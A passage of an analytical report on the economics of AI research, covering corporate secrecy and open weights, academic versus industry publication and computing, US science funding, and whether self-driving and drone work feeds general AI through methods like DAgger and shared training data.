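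Access to finished models is less restricted than access to training code. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's computers. The next most common choice was releasing the weights with no restrictions on use. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify such a model, though they usually cannot retrace the steps its developers took to make it.

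Open weights are the best evidence that commercial competition doesn't have to lead to secrecy. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have released the weights of some of their strongest models. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek also described how it trained its R1 model to reason. A company that is trying to catch up can gain more from attracting users and developers than it loses by helping its rivals. It may also benefit from making the leader's product harder to sell. If so, a company might become more secretive once it took the lead.

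Some organisations release more than a model's weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, also releases the training data and code for its OLMo models. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) praises one of them for achieving results comparable to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In the accompanying chart of scores on a 2025 mathematics contest, however, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, which is impressive for a fully open model of its size but well below the 91.3% to 95.7% scored by the other models shown.

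The volume of open-source AI work is growing quickly. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, have tripled since 2023. Many of these projects are small or adapt existing work. They show that far more people can use AI research, but the companies with the most computing power are disclosing less about how they do theirs.

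### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. Arora and colleagues would expect this kind of spillover to discourage companies from publishing, and Google seems to have concluded that it should publish less.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former staff, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine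 the company releasing the transformer paper now.

Six months is a long delay in AI, but a delayed paper still becomes public. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* makes a more worrying claim, that the company reportedly held back work that made its own models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is true, its published papers give too favourable a picture, and readers cannot tell by how much.

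Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, so readily under the new rules. Start-ups like hers benefit from free research, but the release of AlphaFold 3 supports her concern. DeepMind published its article on the system in May 2024 without the code, and released the code that November, for non-commercial use only, after scientists had protested.

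The restrictions may extend beyond papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that employees in London objected to legally binding limits on what they could say about AI. But DeepMind still publishes, and Waymo, which has the same parent company, released its scaling study two months after the Financial Times report. That study fits the pattern well, because a rival would need a very large set of driving recordings to make full use of it.

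### When secrecy is justified

The argument for commercial secrecy is that companies would invest less without it. Few investors would lend Waymo $5 billion if competitors could copy its software, maps and recordings for free. This argument is strong for things that are expensive to make and cheap to copy, but weak for unflattering test results, which would give rivals little technical help.

Secrecy also wastes effort. Each robotaxi company has to discover many of the same rare problems for itself, sometimes through a crash, so some of the investment that secrecy attracts pays for work another company has already done. No one has measured how much is wasted.

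Safety gives AI companies another reason to withhold results. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses.

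Few cases for secrecy are stronger than this one, because publication would help attackers immediately, while defenders need months to replace their systems. But two companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and secrecy may protect defenders only for a limited time.

The government's role is less clear. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal it. The National Security Agency denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If VandeHei's report is right, national security concerns have begun to limit the pace of commercial AI research as well as its openness.

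Safety can also justify keeping a whole model private. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees of both companies think their strongest unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all.

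None of this requires a company to hide its safety tests. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's report on Llama 4 gave little detail, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what outside evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets. A company that keeps its model private for safety reasons has even more reason to let outsiders report on how safe the model is.

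For self-driving cars, safety mostly favours openness. A description of how a robotaxi misjudged a fallen cyclist could prevent another company's car from making the same mistake, and it is not much use to a criminal. Aviation has long had a system for sharing such information. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of dangerous incidents from pilots and others, removed the names and published the lessons.

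Robotaxi companies could contribute recreated scenes to a shared collection without handing over their software or full recordings. But Waymo, which has the most miles, would give more than it received, so it has little commercial reason to volunteer. A regulator would probably have to make participation a condition of the permit.

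## Who produces AI research and leading models

Companies make nearly all the leading AI models, while universities write most of the research papers. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities made five together, and a university made one without a company's help. Universities wrote 68.1% of AI papers in 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%.

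### Counting models, papers and citations

A count of notable models favours organisations that can afford to train large ones, because one way onto Epoch AI's list is to advance the state of the art, which now usually takes a great deal of computing. If a university invents a better training method and five companies use it, the companies may get five models on the list and the university none. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, made 42 of the 95 models counted.

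A count of papers favours universities, since a company can announce a model in a blog post that no research catalogue includes. It also gives an obscure paper the same weight as the one that introduced the transformer. Stanford HAI uses a program to pick out AI papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue. It counts only papers in English, and its comparison of universities and companies leaves out authors with no known institution.

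In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one author from a company, up from 22% in 2000. This share is far above the 11.5% given earlier, partly because it includes papers co-written with academics and partly because it covers only the leading conferences.

Citations give some idea of which papers mattered. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, and universities produce more of them than companies do. Companies produced 17 of the top 100 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024.

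Some of this drop may come from how Stanford HAI sorts the papers, because it counts joint work by companies and universities separately. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, but the company category has only six, so at least one of Google's must have been a joint paper. The 2024 list will also change as its papers collect more citations.

Companies may also be publishing less of their best work. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large technology companies may increasingly be using their own channels instead of conferences.

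That evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers have little reason to thank their own employer for funding, so the figures are minimums. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, so the researchers substituted another. Companies could have moved papers to NeurIPS without publishing any less. But if companies are holding back their most valuable results, as staff at Google DeepMind have described, counts of papers and citations will increasingly understate how much research they do.

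### The United States, China and Europe

Countries also rank differently depending on the measure:

| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Share of citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Universities' share of the region's AI papers, 2024 | 50.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |

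Europe gets almost a fifth of the citations but made only two notable models, one in France and one in the United Kingdom. It seems to have plenty of capable researchers but few companies that train very large models.

China is catching up with the United States in the most influential research. It contributed to 33 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, while the American figure fell from 64 to 46. (A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.) Government institutions wrote about a quarter of China's AI papers, while companies wrote about a quarter of those from the United States. The Chinese government category presumably includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which contributed to five of the top 100 papers in 2024.

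The national shares are rough because OpenAlex listed no country for 39% of the papers from 2024. Universities wrote 51–55% of the papers in each of the three regions but 68.1% worldwide, so either their share is much larger in the rest of the world or Stanford HAI treated joint papers differently in the two calculations.

### Novel papers and influential papers

Universities and companies could write equally good papers and still do different kinds of research. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, grouping papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 by whether academics, company researchers or mixed teams wrote them.

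One main measure of a paper's influence was whether it ranked among the most-cited 10% of AI papers from its year, based on citations in its first five years. Company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic papers to reach this level. The other main measure was a "disruption" score, which is high if later papers cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. Company papers scored 42% higher on average.

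Companies were much further ahead in making leading models. Liang and colleagues used an existing list of 173 well-known language and vision models that had been the best of their time. In 2022 companies made 25 of these and universities made two.

The researchers measured a paper's novelty by calculating how unusual it was to cite each pair of its references together. One high-scoring paper combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to interpret chest X-rays. By this measure, the median academic paper in 2020 was 2.8 times as novel as the median company paper.

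Company teams might get more citations simply because they are larger or have better-known members. Liang and colleagues therefore controlled for team size, the authors' experience and past citations, the year and the branch of AI. They reported citations on a logarithmic scale. If they used natural logarithms, their results convert to these differences:

| Comparison | Without controls | With controls |
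|---|---|---|
| Citations to company papers, compared with academic papers | 30% more | 20% more |
| Citations to mixed teams' papers, compared with company papers | 25% more | 15% more |
| Academic papers' lead over company papers in novelty | 26 points | 21 points |

The controls explain about a third of companies' advantage in citations and a fifth of universities' advantage in novelty. Liang and colleagues write at one point that the mixed teams' advantage in citations "goes away" after the controls, but in their results it only shrinks.

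Papers by mixed teams of company and academic researchers received the most citations but were less novel than purely academic ones. Judging leadership by the first and last authors, the researchers also found that company-led teams wrote more influential papers, while academic-led teams wrote more novel ones.

Novelty varied more by branch of AI than by type of employer. Robotics papers scored 46 points higher for novelty than language papers, more than twice the gap between academics and companies. But robotics papers received the fewest citations of the five branches, other things being equal, so a ranking by citations would undervalue robotics research regardless of who did it.

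Unusual references are an imperfect sign of new ideas. A researcher who applies a standard neural network to an unfamiliar type of medical scan would score well without inventing much. Citations are imperfect too, because researchers cite tools they use more often than ideas that made them think. The data end before ChatGPT's release. Most of the company researchers had trained at universities, which deserve some of the credit for their work.

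Even so, the results fit the theory of Aghion and colleagues fairly well. Academics have more freedom to try unusual combinations, and companies put more effort into methods that many people can use. In many sciences, novel papers eventually receive at least as many citations as conventional ones, but academic AI papers did not catch up. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so fast that a neglected paper becomes obsolete before anyone notices it.

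### How companies gained the advantage in computing

Companies made about 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By then, their image-recognition models had, on average, 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Across 20 standard AI tests, companies had the best model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on.

The main reason was money. In 2019 Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone. All US civilian agencies together allocated about the same amount to AI in 2021.

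The computing used to train notable models has since doubled roughly every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). That is about a fivefold increase every year, so a university that doubled its computing power annually would still fall behind quickly. The paper also cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, in which a typical respondent could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers.

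In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 6,517 papers from 2022–24 about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Academics led 4,851 of these papers and company researchers led 1,425. The median accepted paper used only four GPUs, and this number did not differ significantly between academic and company papers.

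This does not mean that universities have as much computing power as companies. Only 13% of the papers were about the initial training of a model, by far the most expensive stage. Almost half were about using existing models, the most common being Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Companies also rarely describe their largest training runs in conference papers. University researchers can therefore contribute a great deal with a few chips, but only by studying models that companies choose to release.

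The figures also depend on only the 17% or so of papers that gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed some of the researchers and compared their answers with the published number for 140 papers. For 46% of these papers, the researchers had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments that they left out of the paper.

Institutions with more computing power also tended to produce more highly cited papers. This could be because large experiments lead to better results, but well-equipped institutions also attract well-known researchers, whose work would get more citations anyway.

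### A narrower range of topics

If companies have the most influence over AI research, they may also affect which problems everyone else works on. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in a large online archive of papers. They estimated how much of each paper was about each topic, using a program that finds words that tend to occur together, and then measured how widely AI research was spread across topics.

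The variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than academic papers but influenced later work more. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses in fields such as health.

Klinger and colleagues explain how a method can come to dominate partly by luck. GPUs, which chipmakers developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. Early successes attracted investment, which paid for more data and better chips, making neural networks still more attractive than the alternatives. Continued research on an alternative might benefit the whole field if the main method proved inadequate, but no single company could capture much of that benefit, which is the problem Nelson described in 1959.

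Newer evidence suggests that AI research has continued to concentrate. At the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, the share of papers about foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers were more likely to cite recent work and other industry-funded papers, but the preference for industry-funded work was only about 2%, too small to suggest that companies ignore other research.

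Robotics accounts for a small share of AI papers. Stanford HAI counted about 5,000 on robotics in 2024, out of some 258,000. This probably understates robotics research, because the count covers only computer science and many roboticists publish in engineering journals.

Concentrating research on deep learning isn't necessarily a mistake. Deep learning has advanced much further than many of its critics expected in 2020, and AI has probably progressed faster because so many people worked on it. The greater worry is that problems with few paying customers may get less attention than they deserve, even if deep learning keeps working well.

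### Public computers for researchers

Governments can reduce the gap by giving universities access to shared computers. Allen and Taufer describe two American schemes. ACCESS gives researchers time on public supercomputers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot project, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

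In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version of NAIRR, a small sum by the standards of AI companies. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, the whole award would buy fewer than 1,200 chips. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Allen and Taufer also point out that current funding for ACCESS ends in 2027.

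Public computing schemes do not automatically help the universities with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71% of users and about three-quarters of computing time on the country's shared research computers. Researchers at other universities may not know about these schemes, or may lack the staff and experience to use them.

Other countries face similar shortages. Demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing service grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and the service could meet only about 20% of that demand. Chinese authorities have approved a national computing network to give academics and others access to data and computing power. In September 2025 Germany opened JUPITER, a European public supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. That is enough for serious AI research, but AI researchers must share the machine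 with climate scientists, physicists and many others.

### The National Science Foundation's budget

Universities also need money for salaries and students, and governments provide much of it. Hao and colleagues found that fewer than one in six foundation-model papers named a type of funder, and that about 85% of those had government support. In the United States, the NSF is the main civilian source of government funding for computer science.

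For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*. The administration listed AI among the NSF's priorities but proposed cutting AI funding too. It expected awards to fall from 7,400 in 2025 to 2,900 in 2027, and the success rate for applications from 19% to 8%. It also wanted to halve the number of graduate fellowships, which would reduce the supply of new researchers to companies as well as universities.

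Congress has not agreed to this cut. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 for a bill that would give the NSF $7 billion, 20% less than in 2026 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). In November, Senate appropriators published a draft with a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*), to $8.8 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

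Neither bill had become law by early December. Temporary government funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought Congress would most likely extend it again. This would keep spending at existing levels, perhaps until February or March. Congress also rejected or softened most of the administration's proposed research cuts for 2026, so the NSF will probably end up with much more than $3.96 billion.

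Stable overall funding may not protect small research groups. The NSF's overall funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but Allen and Taufer report that it made about 20% fewer new grants and that the success rate fell from 26% to 19%. They think more of the money is going to large projects at universities with the staff to apply for them. In the most recent year of data, research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile hardly changed.

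Government funding can therefore narrow research too. Academics often need grants to win promotion, so they have good reason to choose topics the government already prioritizes. Allen and Taufer raise this as a concern for the field to investigate, and they do not measure how often it happens. If it is common, universities will have less of the freedom that makes them good at early research.

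## Whether autonomy drives AI in general or borrows from it

A market for self-driving cars and drones could speed up their development without doing much for the rest of AI. Companies make nearly all the leading AI models, but they build most of them to handle text, images and computer code rather than to control vehicles. Profits from autonomy will advance AI as a whole only if they fund methods, chips or data that other kinds of AI can use.

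### The "killer app" claim

A killer app is a product so useful that people adopt a new technology to get it. *Autonomous vehicles as a “killer app” for AI*, a 2021 Brookings article by Robert Seamans of New York University, suggested that self-driving cars could be that product for AI. Seamans found it hard to imagine chatbots or smartphone maps bringing growth on the scale of steam engines or electricity. Self-driving cars might do so by cutting the cost of transport, preventing crashes and changing where people choose to live. He expected this to take a long time. Only 14% of drivers in a 2021 American survey would have trusted a car to drive itself, and Congress had not passed a law on self-driving cars.

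Seamans's claim is about economic growth. It could be true even if self-driving cars don't advance AI research, because they could transform transport with AI that companies had developed for some other purpose. His doubts about chatbots also look weaker now, since OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year and language models soon attracted far more money than self-driving cars did.

Language, search, advertising and cloud computing are also better sources of research money. A slightly better way of choosing adverts earns money as soon as a company installs it, and a badly chosen advert costs almost nothing, but a driving system earns no fares until it is safe enough to carry passengers without a human driver. Search and advertising companies can therefore pay for AI research out of income at every stage, while robotaxi companies have needed patient investors.

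### Spending on autonomy and on data centres

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). With a fifth company included, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

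At the third quarter's rate, the four companies spent about $2.3 billion a day. The largest sums in autonomy look small beside that:

| Money for autonomy | Amount | Time the four companies took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline's fundraising, January 2026 | About $600 million | 6 hours |
| Anduril's fundraising, June 2025 | $2.5 billion | 1 day |
| Waymo's loan, autumn 2026 | $5 billion | 2 days |
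| General Motors' total spending on Cruise | More than $10 billion | 4 days |
| Waymo's fundraising, February 2026 | $16 billion | 7 days |

The comparison is rough. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of the computing power serves ordinary cloud customers. Waymo will spend its money over several years, so the real gap is wider. Even if only a tenth of the four companies' spending went on AI research, that amount would be more than three times the $21 billion that Waymo raised and borrowed in 2026.

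Autonomy has also received money from the larger industry. Google funded its self-driving project largely from advertising profits for a decade before Waymo took outside investment. Autonomy has therefore provided less funding to AI in general than it received from search advertising.

A small industry can still have good ideas that everyone else uses, so the techniques need a separate look.

### Imitation learning and its correction

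Autonomy's best-documented contribution to the rest of AI is a way to fix a weakness in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. ALVINN learned to steer this way in the 1980s. The weakness is that small errors take the car into situations the expert rarely recorded, where the program steers badly and the car drifts further. This may be partly why NVIDIA's systems kept leaving the road in simulation.

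Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how much mistakes can compound when a program imitates an expert. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and has to make T decisions in a row. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, we would expect about Tε of them. With compounding, there can be as many as T²ε, so doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the number of mistakes. For an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 decisions, the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

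Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. An expert drives, and the program learns to copy the recorded decisions.
2. The program drives, and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert goes through those situations and gives the right decision for each one.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train the program again.
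5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

The program then practices recovering from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T² if an expert could recover quickly from any single mistake and the program can learn all the collected examples well.

One test of DAgger used a kart-racing video game with a track floating in space. A program that only copied a human player kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copying program often got stuck against obstacles because the planning program it learned from always jumped early and so never showed how to escape from that position.

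Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed DAgger with funding from the US Navy's research office and a Canadian research council. It is therefore good evidence that research on autonomous machines can help other fields, but weak evidence that a market for those machines does. Waymo later contributed to work on the same problem. Its ChauffeurNet system learned how to return to course by training on recordings that engineers had altered to put the car off course.

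Robotics researchers still rely on DAgger. In *VbotNav-0* (2026), removing the DAgger examples cut a robot's success rate by 17 percentage points. In *What Transfers in Navigation?*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a route-planning program as the expert, which avoids the expense of asking a person. After they added 83,600 corrections from indoor spaces, equal to 1.25% of the original training data, the success rate rose from 96.7% to 100% indoors and increased slightly outdoors.

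In 2023 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind also applied the idea to language models. They had a small model write text and a larger one correct it word by word, so that the small model learned from its own mistakes. This is probably the clearest case of a method for steering machines now helping to train chatbots.

### Simulators and low-power chips

Self-driving researchers have built simulators on technology from the video game industry. CARLA, a free driving simulator released in 2017, came from Intel, Toyota's research institute and a Spanish computer-vision centre. It runs on Unreal Engine, which Epic Games developed for video games. Autonomy gave researchers a reason to make simulated sensors and traffic more realistic, but gamers had already paid for most of the graphics development.

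The case that small drones advanced low-power computing is stronger, because a drone that fits in a palm cannot carry a graphics card. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) describes how researchers ran DroNet, a neural network for steering drones, on the GAP8 chip. The navigation system used only 64 milliwatts. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) gave other researchers the software and the hardware design.

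A French start-up developed the GAP8 chip for battery-powered sensors rather than for drones, starting from open designs by universities in Zurich and Bologna. The drone work later showed what such a chip could do.

Data centres matter far more than cars to the makers of large AI chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue was $115.2 billion from data centres and $1.7 billion from the car industry. A company with sales split this way will design its main chips for data centres and adapt the technology for cars.

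### General AI in cars and drones

Self-driving cars and drones have borrowed a great deal from general AI. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017) used a drone's recorded collisions to train it to avoid obstacles. The drone's network had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs assembled by academics, so it needed flight data only for the last part of its training.

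Self-driving research next adopted transformers, which Google researchers had designed for translation. In 2023 Waymo's MotionLM treated driving like language, turning movements into a vocabulary of symbols and predicting the next one. Waymo's scaling study used the same approach, so even the company's best evidence for the value of driving data depends on a method developed for text.

Waymo borrowed a whole model for *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It took Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and trained it further on driving recordings. EMMA takes in video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and produces a planned path as a list of coordinates in ordinary text. The researchers used text, as in Google's robot-arm model RT-2, rather than special symbols, as in MotionLM, to make the most of what Gemini had already learned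 from the internet.

Before giving a path, EMMA can write out its reasoning in four parts: the general scene, the important objects and their positions, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision such as keeping to a low speed. Existing Waymo software and Gemini generated the training examples for this reasoning, so nobody had to write them by hand. Hwang and colleagues also found that training one model to plan paths, detect objects and map lanes improved its performance at all three.

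EMMA achieved the best published planning results on nuScenes, although that test largely leaves out the difficult part of driving. Hwang and colleagues reported that EMMA could not use lidar or radar, needed more computing than conventional driving models, and would be expensive to test in a realistic simulator. General AI gave Waymo a quick start, but much specialised work remained.

World models, which predict how a scene will change, have moved both from self-driving to general AI and from general AI to self-driving. In 2023 Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained an early one, GAIA-1, on recordings of London streets, and it could generate artificial driving videos. But in February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo adapted it to generate lidar data as well as video, including scenes its cars had hardly ever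 recorded, such as a tornado. Kong and colleagues likewise began with Cosmos, a video model NVIDIA developed for robots and vehicles.

RT-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo are vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions into movements. Google paid for RT-2, which its researchers built from models trained on images and text from the internet. Such models could eventually let cars, drones and robot arms share much of their software, but they don't yet. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers working on object handling and on navigation have long used different models, tests and ways of representing actions. The survey describes two recent models as early signs of a merger, and suggests that the main obstacle may now be data and testing rather than network design.

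### Speed and safety

The need for fast responses is one way autonomy could push AI in a direction that text would not, since a moving car can't pause the way a chatbot can. Kong and colleagues' four-legged robot needed about 0.8 seconds for each prediction, in which time a car at 30 mph travels almost 11 metres. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) reports a delay of up to half a second on a powerful graphics card for a single model that can guide robots, drones and cars. By contrast, MAVLab's racing drone used a tiny network that could only race, and it sent 500 commands a second.

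Engineers need a way to combine broad knowledge with fast reactions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that EMMA could simply produce the path first and skip the written reasoning when time is short. Faster models would help elsewhere too, but chatbot companies already have a strong reason to develop them, because a model that needs less computation is cheaper to run.

Datamation's *Intel's Work With Autonomous Cars Redefines AI* predicted that self-driving cars would arrive around the middle of the decade with a rich set of safety rules, which engineers could then apply to "robots and AIs everyplace". The rules would balance risk against usefulness instead of demanding perfection.

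That attitude is sensible for any AI system, but the rules will be of little use outside driving. A safe following distance depends on speed and braking, and has no equivalent in a chatbot. Similar evidence is also hard to gather for other AI systems. Waymo's safety researchers can compare crashes per million miles with those of human drivers because police and insurers have kept records for decades. There is no similar record of how often human advisers give dangerous advice. Other AI companies could still adopt the practice of counting failures in everyday use and comparing them with those of people doing the same job.

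### Whether driving data helps other machines

Text contains little direct information about how a scene changes when a camera moves, so recordings from cars might be useful to other robots. An early success is DroNet, a network that steers drones. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) explains that flying a drone through city traffic to collect training data would be dangerous. The researchers instead taught DroNet to steer using a public collection of more than 70,000 images recorded from cars, and to recognise likely collisions using footage from a camera on a bicycle's handlebars. A drone using the network could fly along streets, and even through corridors and car parks.

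The car images came from Udacity, the online education company that Sebastian Thrun co-founded, and are still in use. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes training with about 39,100 of them.

It is harder to show that driving data improves a robot that already has suitable data of its own. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 18 datasets from robot arms, mobile robots and cars. On five tasks, such as picking an object out of clutter, a robot arm had a 20% higher success rate when the network was trained on all of them than when it was trained on arm data alone. The US armed forces, the National Science Foundation, Ford and Volkswagen supported the work.

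Most of that benefit may have come from the mobile robots. Yang and colleagues measured how well the network's internal activity reflected the arm's distance from its goal, and adding driving data to the other navigation data made almost no difference. Three ground robots also improved by an average of about 13% when the researchers added data from robot arms, but by only about 7% when they added driving data as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, as the researchers say of their navigation results. Recordings from indoor spaces and pavements helped the arm, while those from forest trails and off-road driving did not.

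*MiMo-Embodied* (2025), from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, provides the cleanest comparison. Xiaomi gave the same starting model different kinds of extra training, then tested it with questions about robot tasks and driving:

| Extra training data | Average score on robot tasks | Average score on driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robots only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
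| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in stages, with further training in reasoning | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving data alone made the model worse at robot tasks. Mixing it with robot data raised the robot-task score by 1.8 points but lowered the driving score by 2.2. The scores in the last row are much higher, but that model was also trained in step-by-step reasoning and with reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't all be due to the order of the data. Xiaomi also reports that robot data alone gave strong results in both areas, but the driving score it gives, 32.3, contradicts this. Most of these tests involve answering questions about pictures, which is easier than controlling a robot.

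Kong and colleagues found larger gains, but mainly in the opposite direction. They trained one model on data from indoor robots, outdoor robots, drones and cars, and compared it with models trained for a single task. The combined model scored 40.7 on driving, compared with 35.2 for the single-task model, and its success rate at following flight instructions was 55%, compared with 42%. Driving made up less than 1% of the examples, so most of the improvement must have come from the other machines' data.

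About four-fifths of the drone's additional successes came from staying at the destination instead of flying past it. It seems to have learned this from the ground robots' data, which covered the skill well. The car drove more safely but made slightly less progress, perhaps because it had also learned to slow down and stop. The drone and driving data did not help the ground robots, whose success rates fell by about one percentage point indoors and half a point outdoors.

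Other projects include driving data without showing what it contributes. Driving data makes up about a fifth of the training examples in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), and most of it comes from a public collection. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* reports that training on several tasks together improved performance on all of them, but does not test the effect of driving data separately. Some researchers doubt that combining data from different machines is a good idea. *Less Is More* (2026) suggests that it may mainly be a way to enlarge small datasets. A four-legged robot that learns from wheeled ones, for example, might needlessly avoid stairs.

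Very few experiments of this kind exist, and none of them shows that driving or flight data improves AI outside robotics. A robotaxi fleet records millions of miles of streets each week, but almost nothing about how to pick up a cup. For robots with hands, engineers have found a more obvious source of data in recordings of people using their own hands. *UniWAM* (2026) used about 10,000 hours of recordings, roughly half from people and half from robots. *IronMind* (2026) relied mainly on video filmed from a person's point of view to train a humanoid robot.
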